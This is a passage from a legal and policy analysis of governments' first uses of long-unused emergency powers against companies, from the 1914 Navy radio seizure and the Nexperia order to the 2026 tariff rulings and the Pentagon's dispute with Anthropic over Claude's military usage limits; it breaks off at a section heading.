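This case roughly fits the threat view of how a first use should happen. A company doubted that the government would act, lost its station and then complied. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over the private stations it wanted and closed the rest, including those of amateurs who had not refused any demand.

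The telegraph and telephone takeover began with a labor dispute. In June 1918 the National War Labor Board sided with telegraph workers whom Western Union had dismissed for joining a union. Wilson personally asked the telegraph companies to accept the board's terms. Postal Telegraph agreed, but Western Union refused, and the union threatened to strike. Congress gave Wilson power to take over the wires on July 16. He used it six days later, and the government took control at the end of the month.

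The power was less than a week old when the government used it, so this case is no evidence about disuse, but it is better evidence about readiness. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who took charge of the wires, had wanted public ownership of them since 1913. He also needed few new staff because the companies' own managers kept running the networks.

The takeover also covered the telephone companies, although the dispute was with one telegraph company. Burleson raised telephone rates, and the Supreme Court rejected the states' attempts to stop him. Wilson signed another order to take over the undersea cables on November 2, 1918, nine days before the armistice. The companies got their wires back at the end of July 1919, more than eight months after the fighting stopped.

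### Federal Reserve lending under section 13(3)

Unlike the other powers here, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the government help a company rather than command it. Congress added it in July 1932, when banks were failing and ordinary businesses could not borrow. The section let the Federal Reserve lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the borrower could not get credit elsewhere. The Federal Reserve made 123 such loans by 1936, worth about $1.5 million in total, and then made none for 72 years.

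Several crises occurred in those years. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad collapsed and could not repay its short-term debt, which frightened investors away from other companies' debt. Instead of lending to the railroad, the Federal Reserve encouraged banks to borrow from the Fed and lend to troubled companies, and it lifted a cap on the interest that banks could pay on large short-term deposits. When New York City nearly went bankrupt in 1975, Congress eventually provided loans. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to failing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together its creditors, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion of their own money.

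In each case officials found an easier way to get much the same result. By March 2008 they were running out of such options. The investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of cash, and it could not borrow directly from the Federal Reserve as a commercial bank could. On March 14 the Federal Reserve used section 13(3) to lend it $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase, and JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm that weekend. In September the Federal Reserve used the same power to offer the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80 percent.

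The power had gone unused for 72 years, but Congress had updated it in that time. In 1991 Congress widened the collateral that the Federal Reserve could accept, partly so that it could lend to securities firms. The law normally required five members of the Federal Reserve's board to approve a loan. Only four were available for the Bear Stearns vote, so they relied on an exception that Congress had added after the September 11 attacks. The Federal Reserve also lent against collateral every day, so it needed no new organization to use the power.

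No company had refused a request, though AIG's directors had little real choice. In 2010 Congress barred loans designed to rescue a single company and required the Treasury Secretary's approval for others. The Federal Reserve used its emergency lending power again within days of the pandemic shutdown in March 2020, after a gap of about one decade, compared with about seven decades before the previous use.

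### Section 706 after September 11

The attacks of September 2001 were about as strong a test of section 706 as a peacetime country is likely to face. No president had seriously used the section for about half a century. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency on September 14, which made the radio powers available, and he could easily have proclaimed a threat of war, which the wire powers require. The attacks also badly damaged a major telephone building next to the World Trade Center.

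Bush did not use the section. The government had already arranged for telephone companies to give officials' calls priority when lines were congested, and Verizon worked to repair the lines that the New York Stock Exchange needed, so controlling the network would have added little. The administration was willing to halt private businesses, since the Federal Aviation Administration had used its ordinary authority over air traffic to ground every civilian aircraft in the country within about an hour of the first crash.

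That autumn the National Security Agency began collecting Americans' call records with the help of large carriers, but Qwest refused the agency's request. In 2006 a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive said the company had refused because the agency had no court order. The government did not take over Qwest in response. Section 706 would have been a clumsy way to get records, and the other carriers were already cooperating.

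### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other functions.

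The statute was old but still in use. Apple had helped investigators get data from about 70 earlier phones. Forcing a company to write new software that weakened its product was much more unusual, and Apple refused. It said the work would take six to ten engineers up to four weeks, and that other governments and police forces would then demand the same thing.

The FBI told the court it had no other way into the iPhone. On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible method. A week later it said the method had worked and dropped the case. The judge never ruled on Apple's objections. Apple was under an order for six weeks but never had to carry it out, so this was at most an incomplete use of the power.

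In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had not asked all of its own specialists for help before going to court. The head of one unit knew of a contractor that was about 90 percent of the way to developing a way to unlock the phone. Officials who say they have no alternative may not have searched thoroughly for one. Some at the FBI may also have wanted a court victory more than they wanted the phone unlocked, because a ruling would have helped in later cases.

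### The ventilator order to General Motors

In March 2020 American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors had begun working with Ventec, a small manufacturer, to build Ventec's machines at a factory in Kokomo, Indiana. Officials hesitated over the price, which reportedly exceeded $1 billion for up to 80,000 machines. President Donald Trump had said he would rather not use the Defense Production Act, and business groups had lobbied against it.

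On March 27 the companies announced that they would go ahead at Kokomo. Hours later, Trump ordered the health department to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritize a ventilator contract, saying the company was "wasting time". On April 8 the department signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, which General Motors delivered by about the end of August.

General Motors had not refused to make ventilators before Trump's order, though the order may have ended the haggling over price. It also let the company put its own orders first with its suppliers, which was useful because each ventilator contained hundreds of parts. Priority orders were routine at the Pentagon, and the health department already had rules for issuing them, but using one publicly against a carmaker was new. The political pressure on Trump to look decisive probably explains that better than any obstruction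 by General Motors.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

The clearest recent case of a long-unused power comes from the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952, under which a minister can order the owner of goods to keep them available "in preparation for emergencies". Such an order might require the owner to keep the goods in place, preserve them properly or not use them up, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. No minister had given one before September 30, 2025, even during the oil embargo of 1973 or the pandemic. Legislators still amended the law during that time. The last substantial amendment took effect in 2005, and technical changes were made as late as 2021, according to Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans (2025), in *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers.

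Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It produces most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. The Chinese company Wingtech has held a majority stake since December 2019.

The government first tried to persuade Nexperia to change how it was run. The company had approached the economics ministry in late 2023 about foreign concerns over its ownership, and the two sides held discussions for more than a year. According to the official timeline in Karremans (2025), *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, the ministry received its first warning on September 18, 2025. It heard that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company he controlled, and that plans to close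 or shrink the European sites were advanced. The minister, Vincent Karremans, decided in principle to intervene a week later and issued the order on September 30.

Nexperia seems to have stopped cooperating, though it had not openly refused a request. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* quotes a later court finding that agreements with the ministry "were no longer adhered to".

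#### What the order forbade

For up to a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Nexperia described this as a ban on moving parts of the company, dismissing executives or taking certain other decisions without the government's permission. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's chip supply, but ordinary production and exports had to continue. The press typically called this a seizure, as in Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025). Karremans rejected that description and said the state was only a supervisor.

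Members of parliament asked him which emergency justified the order. He replied that a serious threat to economic security could count, and that the emergency had to be conceivable but not in sight (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris*). This standard is so low that most makers of an important product could meet it. A law about keeping goods available had become a way to supervise a company's patents and personnel, which is the kind of new use the crisis view predicts.

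Karremans said he had considered other tools and found this the only suitable and proportionate one. Investment screening was a poor fit because Wingtech had bought the company years earlier and no new deal was pending. Outsiders cannot check the rest of his reasoning because the cabinet refused to publish its legal advice.

The ministry was fairly well prepared to enforce the order, and on the same day gave the job to an existing department that supervised economic security. It was less prepared for the order to become public. The minister's first letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), explains that he had kept the order confidential and published a statement only when third parties made it public on October 12. If the order had stayed secret, researchers would still be listing the Act as never used.

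#### The parallel court case

On October 1, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to investigate how Zhang was running the company. The court suspended him almost immediately. After a hearing the following week, it appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator.

The court case supported the government's order, although the two were legally separate, as the government says. The state joined the case and backed the directors. In *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025), the minister explains that the order reached foreign factories through head office's control over its subsidiaries, so it depended on management's cooperation. The court made that cooperation more likely by removing Zhang, whose conduct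 had prompted the order. Without the ruling, the ministry would have been relying on him to obey.

#### The American export rules

The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials warned the Dutch that further trouble was likely unless Nexperia replaced its chief executive. On September 29, 2025, the day before the Dutch order, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia.

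Karremans told parliament that American officials played no part in his decision, and that earlier talks with them had mainly concerned the damage the rule might do to Nexperia. The timing will make many people doubt this, but the rule could have influenced his decision without any American request. The Amsterdam court found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", and that change was what alarmed the ministry.

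#### China's response and the suspension of the order

On October 4 China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. News reports usually called this a ban, while Karremans described it as a licensing requirement. The difference mattered little to customers at first, because licenses were slow and uncertain. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico that makes its HR-V. Nissan cut production at two plants.

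The ministry meant its order to protect the supply of chips and designed it so that exports could continue. But it could not control what Beijing would do, and the order led to a chip shortage. Karremans said that officials had considered various scenarios beforehand, but he would not describe them.

The crisis eased largely because of talks between the United States and China, which announced on November 1 that exports would resume. China began granting exemptions, and Just Auto reported that one company had received its exemption in writing. On November 19 Karremans suspended the order after 50 days, calling this a response to Chinese goodwill. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer that day, he also cited the court's measures, which he said made him more confident that the company would behave. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

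The government then went back to holding the power as a threat. In December Karremans said that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve, a month after he told parliament that another use of the Act was highly unlikely. A company hearing both statements would struggle to judge how serious the threat was. In a parliamentary debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, a member of the small Volt party accepted that the government had to step in but criticized the messy way it had done so. Karremans had told *The Guardian* that he would do the same again.

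#### The position in late 2026

The court's measures stayed in force after the order was suspended, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension. The order had a maximum term of one year and would have expired at the end of September 2026, unless suspending the order also paused the term.

Nexperia has in effect split in two. Head office stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory in late 2025, and the Chinese unit found its own suppliers. By August 2026 the unit said its chip production was almost entirely local, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. Nexperia has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026) reports that the company's interim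 chief executive expected the worst shortages to end by the end of the year.

The two sides are also suing each other. *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Wingtech wants about $1.2 billion and its control of Nexperia restored, and that a court in the Chinese city of Dongguan has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim.

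On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million. The court also let its appointees look for investors who might take a minority or majority stake. Wingtech calls their plans expropriation and intends to appeal.

Whether the intervention worked depends on what would have happened without it. Karremans argues that Europe would have lost its last factories for these chips, and the evidence about Zhang's plans makes that plausible. But Karremans also said he wanted to preserve a balance in which Europe made the wafers and Asia finished the chips, so that each needed the other. The Chinese unit no longer seems to need European wafers, so that balance has mostly gone.

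### Conditions that recur

| Case | Years unused | Trigger | Had the company refused? | Substitutes | Were officials ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siasconset radio station, 1914 | 2 | Message from a British warship | Yes, it rejected censorship | Censors in the station | Yes, the Navy ran its own radio service | Used; reopened once the company complied |
| US telegraph and telephone networks, 1918 | Under a week | Threatened strike | Western Union had; telephone companies had not | Labor board ruling and a personal request | Yes, and Burleson was eager | Used; ended in July 1919 |
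| Section 13(3), crises of 1970, 1975 and 1998 | 34 to 62 | Large borrowers near failure | No | Loans through banks, aid from Congress, a private rescue | Partly | Not used |
| Section 706, 2001 | About 50 | Terrorist attacks | Qwest reportedly had, over call records | Voluntary cooperation and existing priority arrangements | Yes | Not used |
| Section 13(3), 2008 | 72 | Imminent collapse of Bear Stearns | No | None quick enough | Yes | Used; narrowed in 2010 and used again in 2020 |
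| Apple, 2016 | Statute in regular use, but the demand was new | Locked phone after an attack | Yes | A contractor's method of unlocking the phone | Yes, for the court case | Order obtained, then dropped |
| General Motors, 2020 | Routine for defense, new for a carmaker | Feared ventilator shortage and a price dispute | No | An ordinary contract, nearly agreed | Mostly | Used; 30,000 ventilators delivered |
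| Nexperia, 2025 | 73 | Transfers of technology and money abroad | Not openly, but it had stopped keeping agreements | Nearly two years of voluntary talks | Yes for supervision, no for China's response | Used; suspended after 50 days |

The number of years a power had gone unused explains very little about when it was first used. Officials did not use section 13(3) after 34 years but did after 72. Long disuse didn't prevent the Dutch order either, though it may have made the order more surprising to Nexperia, because companies are unlikely to fear a power that nobody mentions.

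A company's refusal to cooperate is also a poor predictor of whether a government will use its powers. Marconi and Western Union lost control of their property after refusing, but Apple and reportedly Qwest also refused and kept control of theirs. General Motors and the telephone companies received orders without having refused. Cooperative companies may still be less likely to receive orders.

The best predictor in these cases is whether officials thought another tool would work in time. They had one in 1970, 1998 and 2001, and found one at the last moment in 2016. In 1918, in 2008 and in the Nexperia case, they believed they had only days or weeks and that persuasion or other tools had failed. This pattern partly reflects how officials justify their actions, because those who use an extraordinary power nearly always say they had no choice, as the FBI wrongly did in 2016.

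Officials also used powers that needed little new organization. The Navy already had radio operators, the Federal Reserve already lent against collateral, and the telephone companies' managers kept the lines working. The Dutch ministry mostly had to approve or block other people's decisions.

The General Motors order is the main exception, because the government could still have reached an ordinary contract with the company when Trump issued it. He was under pressure to act, the order was easy to issue, and the company was already doing most of what he wanted. A government in that position may use a power mainly to show that it is in charge.

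## Whether courts hold long disuse against a power

A company that receives the first order under an old power will probably challenge it in court, and may argue that nobody has used the power for decades. American and English judges generally reject that argument. If they accepted it, unused powers would weaken in law as well as in politics. However, American courts sometimes treat long disuse as evidence that a power never existed, and this reasoning helped defeat President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026.

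### The rule that laws do not lapse

Courts in the United States and England have held that even very old laws and legal rights survive long disuse. In 1950 the District of Columbia prosecuted a restaurant company, John R. Thompson, for refusing to serve Black customers, relying partly on an 1873 law that officials had not enforced for decades. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the law was still in force. In England in 1818, a man accused of murder, Abraham Thornton, claimed a right to trial by combat, and the judges agreed that he still had it. Parliament abolished the right the next year.

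Courts in a few places do hold long disuse against a law. Scottish courts can treat very old Scottish acts as lapsed. West Virginia's highest court accepts desuetude, or long disuse, as a defense to some criminal charges if people have openly broken the law for years and officials have conspicuously not enforced it. That defense would rarely help a company facing a reserve power, because nobody can openly violate an order that the government has never issued.

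Conventions do not change the legal position either. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Canada recognized a convention but declined to enforce it, and seven of the nine judges rejected the argument that long observance can turn a convention into law. They also said that disallowance had fallen into disuse but was still legally available. A company might persuade a court to declare that a convention exists, which could embarrass the government, but the disuse of a reserve power over companies would rarely meet Jennings's test for a convention.

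### Disuse as evidence of what a statute means

Disuse counted against the Federal Trade Commission in a 1941 case, when it tried to regulate sales that a candy maker made entirely within Illinois. The Supreme Court said that authority Congress had actually granted "cannot evaporate through lack of administrative exercise". But it also reasoned that Congress had probably not granted a power if officials with every reason to claim it had never done so. The Court ruled against the commission, which had made no such claim for 25 years.

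A company therefore gains little by arguing that a clearly granted power has lapsed through disuse. If the law's wording is vague, the company has a better chance arguing that the law never granted the power.

The argument that long disuse counts against a power is now part of the major questions doctrine, under which courts are suspicious when the executive finds a vast new power in an old or vague statute. The government must then point to "clear congressional authorization", in the words of *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In that case the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court refused to read those words as letting the agency force a national shift away from coal, a power the agency had never claimed before.

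Courts sometimes uphold a new use of a power. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a workplace safety agency's vaccine rule for 84 million workers, partly because the agency had never issued such a broad public health rule. On the same day it let the health department require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers, although the federal government had not traditionally required this either. The department already set many safety conditions for hospitals, so the new rule was closer to its usual work.

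### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump relied on two words in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, "regulate" and "importation", to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with exceptions for some goods. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

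Only three of the six justices, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They thought Congress would not have handed over its power to tax in such vague language. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough without the doctrine.

All six justices agreed on the textual argument. The Act lists nine things the president may do, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them is taxing. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. When Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually limits the rate or the duration. Kagan calculated that the Act's verbs and objects combine into 99 possible actions, and that apart from the disputed one, none has anything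 to do with raising revenue.

Disuse appears in both lines of reasoning. Roberts, writing for three justices, called it "telling" that no president had used the Act for tariffs in half a century. In the part of the opinion that all six justices in the majority joined, they went further and called this "strong evidence" that the power did not exist. Kagan added that eight presidents had used the Act for other purposes while relying on different laws for tariffs. A majority of the Court is therefore willing to count disuse against a claimed power, even without the major questions doctrine.

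Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, objected that the Act did not grant a "use-it-or-lose-it" power. He argued that recent presidents had not often faced emergencies in which tariffs would help. He added that an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariffs under the same words in the older Trading with the Enemy Act. The majority replied that one narrow ruling by a specialized court had not settled what the words meant.

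Kavanaugh's first objection would be stronger in a case about AI. Presidents since 1977 have often wanted tariffs and used other laws to impose them, so their failure to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for that purpose is informative. No president before the 2020s had any reason to stop a frontier AI developer from training a model. The lack of such orders under the Defense Production Act is therefore weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1950.

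It is also unclear how far the major questions doctrine reaches in a security crisis. The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But Kavanaugh would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, and he counted six justices who would not: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept the doctrine at all. A government that ordered an AI developer to stop would almost certainly describe the order as a matter of national security, so the company would be safer relying on the statute's text than on the doctrine.

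Clear statutory text can also make disuse irrelevant. Section 706 plainly covers radio stations, so a station owner would gain nothing by citing its long disuse. Disuse might help the owner of a data center, because the section may not cover data centers.

### The turn to section 122

Four days after the Supreme Court's ruling, a new 10 percent tariff took effect under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The section lets the president impose tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. No president had used it for that before (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026).

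Section 122 expressly mentions duties, so its 52 years of disuse were a weak argument against the tariffs. The dispute was over whether the president had met the section's conditions, and on May 7 the Court of International Trade ruled 2 to 1 that he had not. Akers, Childress and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Court of International Trade Invalidates the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs*, explain that the administration had not based the tariffs on the kind of deficit Congress had in mind in 1974.

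The ruling protected only the importers who had sued and the state of Washington. The government appealed and quickly won a temporary stay of the ruling, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On June 11 the appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariffs during the appeal and said the government was likely to win. The tariffs expired on July 24. *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing over them that September.

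On July 20 Trump used another unused power, section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, to put 50 percent tariffs on some Canadian goods by proclamation. Mondaq's *Canada Trade* (2026) says no president had used the section in the nearly 100 years since Congress passed it.

For many other countries, the administration used section 301 of the Trade Act, a familiar law that requires an investigation first. Mondaq's *Business Impact Of New US Section 301 Tariffs On Thailand* (2026) describes a 12.5 percent tariff that began the day the section 122 tariff ended. In November the administration proposed section 301 tariffs on 14 economies. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) calculates that these economies account for about 65 percent of foreign GDP, and most of the proposed rates are close to those the Supreme Court struck down.

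The Supreme Court's ruling stopped one new use of an old law and prompted the first use of at least one other. It also pushed the government toward laws with time limits, rate caps or hearings, which give importers some protection. Similarly, an AI developer that defeated an order under one statute might soon receive a new order under a different statute.

### The steel seizure of 1952

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading American case on a president taking over companies without relying on a statute. Steelworkers were about to strike in April 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

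Truman relied on his general constitutional powers as president and commander in chief to seize the steel mills. He could have asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days under a 1947 labor law, but did not. While drafting that law, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the seizure was unlawful.

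Justice Jackson agreed with the result, and judges still use the three categories he set out in his separate opinion:

- If Congress has authorized the president's action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its weakest.

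Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. A president who uses a reserve power in a statute is in the strongest category, even if nobody has used that power before. An AI developer that received an order under the Defense Production Act would therefore be in a weaker position than the steel companies were. It would have to show that the Act did not cover the order before it could argue that the president had acted without Congress.

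*Youngstown* also suggests that frequent use can strengthen a president's claim. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could help show what powers a president has. This gives a company a reason to contest even a mild first order, because unchallenged orders may later become evidence for the government.

### Canada's first use of its Emergencies Act

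The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) ruled in January 2026 on the first use of Canada's Emergencies Act. Parliament passed the Act in 1988, but no government used it until February 14, 2022. By then, protesters against COVID-19 rules, many of them truck drivers, had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks and blocked several border crossings.

Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency and gave orders to private companies. Banks had to freeze the accounts of people involved in the protests, without a court order. Crowdfunding platforms and payment companies had to register with Canada's financial intelligence agency and report suspicious transactions. The government could also require towing companies to remove trucks. Banks froze about 280 accounts before the government ended the emergency on February 23.

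The banks had little reason to sue, because the order protected them from lawsuits for complying with it. Civil liberties groups and some of the protesters sued instead, and in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled for several of them. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that won, he held that neither the facts nor the law justified declaring an emergency.

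The Federal Court of Appeal agreed, holding that the government had exceeded its legal authority and infringed the right to free expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the account freezes and related information sharing breached the protection against searches.

Canada's government lost the court challenge to its 2022 use of the Emergencies Act because it had not met the Act's written conditions, one of which is a threat that existing laws cannot deal with. The Act's 34 years of disuse did not decide the case. The case was fairly close, since a public inquiry led by Justice Paul Rouleau had reluctantly concluded in 2023 that the government had met the conditions.

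Companies elsewhere may not be able to rely on this result. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) says that courts in countries with an English legal tradition have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists, and Lawfare describes the Canadian ruling as a notable exception.

### How long the orders stood

| Order | Time until a court first ruled against it | Time until a final ruling on appeal | How long the order lasted |
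|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 1952 | 21 days | 55 days, Supreme Court | 55 days |
| Worldwide emergency tariffs, April 2025 | 56 days | 324 days, Supreme Court | 324 days |
| Section 122 tariffs, February 2026 | 72 days | Still pending in the fall of 2026 | 150 days |
| Canada's emergency, February 2022 | About 23 months | About 47 months, Federal Court of Appeal | 9 days |

None of these challengers got lasting relief in the first few weeks. In all three American cases, a higher court soon suspended the first ruling, within a day in 1952 and 2025, so the government could carry on while it appealed. In Canada, no judge ruled on whether the emergency was lawful until nearly two years after it ended.

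Courts can move faster than the Supreme Court did in the steel case. In September 2020 a federal judge blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to start. But TikTok had several weeks' warning, which a company might not get in a real emergency. The Dutch minister suspended the Nexperia order after 50 days, less time than the Supreme Court took to decide the steel case, one of its fastest major rulings.

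In a two-week crisis, an AI developer challenging a government order would depend almost entirely on winning a temporary restraining order in the first few days. If that failed, the government's order would probably end before any court decided whether it was legal.

The value of a late court victory depends on what the government took. Importers can ask for their money back. Buchanan, Simeone and Mayer (2026), in *How Cos. Can Fight Consumers' Tariff Refund Class Actions*, put the duties collected under the emergency tariffs at $165 billion or more. Moroses (2026) reports in *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* that the government was still fighting an order to refund every importer nearly nine months after the ruling. A developer that had to delay a model for two weeks might also recover some of its losses. But if it had to hand over its model weights, officials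 would still know what they had learned from them, even if a court later ordered every copy destroyed.

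## The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic and what followed

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, three days to drop two limits on how the military could use them. He said that if the company refused, he would either cut it off from government work or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and the government did not use the Act. It instead excluded the company under two little-known procurement laws, and courts have disagreed about whether that was legal.

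### Each side's reasons

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar "any lawful use" wording.

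Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company was not second-guessing their operations, and repeatedly offered to help them move to another supplier.

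The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides what the military may lawfully do. It also worried that Claude might not work when needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. An Anthropic executive later asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but officials still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the officials, arguing that a supplier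 of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that this could have cut off the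 computing Anthropic needs to operate, because Amazon and Google both supply that computing and sell to the Pentagon.

### Why the Defense Production Act was a poor fit

Rozenshtein argued the day after the ultimatum that the Act's usefulness depended on what the Pentagon wanted. An ordinary priority order would have been enough to make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before other customers, but the Pentagon already had Claude and was objecting to the terms.

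It is much less clear whether the Act would have let the Pentagon change those terms. The government could argue that Claude without the two limits is the same product, since the model would not change. It could also rely on the allocation power's broad wording about conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them, so the government was demanding a new product. Commerce's rule on regular terms of sale helps the company somewhat, though Commerce can override it. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation wording favored the government on this question, though neither side had an easy case.

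The government would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument was that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Act is a stronger basis than the 1789 law the FBI used, because it expressly lets the government compel companies to supply things. But Anthropic could also have raised a free speech claim. Courts have not settled whether a developer's training choices are a form of expression, but if they are, an order to reverse them might force the company to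 express values it rejects.

The two courts that later heard the dispute described Anthropic's limits differently, which affects what the Pentagon needed to demand. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If so, new contract terms would have been enough. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, described the restrictions as something Anthropic had trained into the model. If that is right, the Pentagon might have needed to demand retraining, and its legal case for that demand was the weakest.

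Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defense and a designation would have treated it as a danger. Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government.

### The two designation laws

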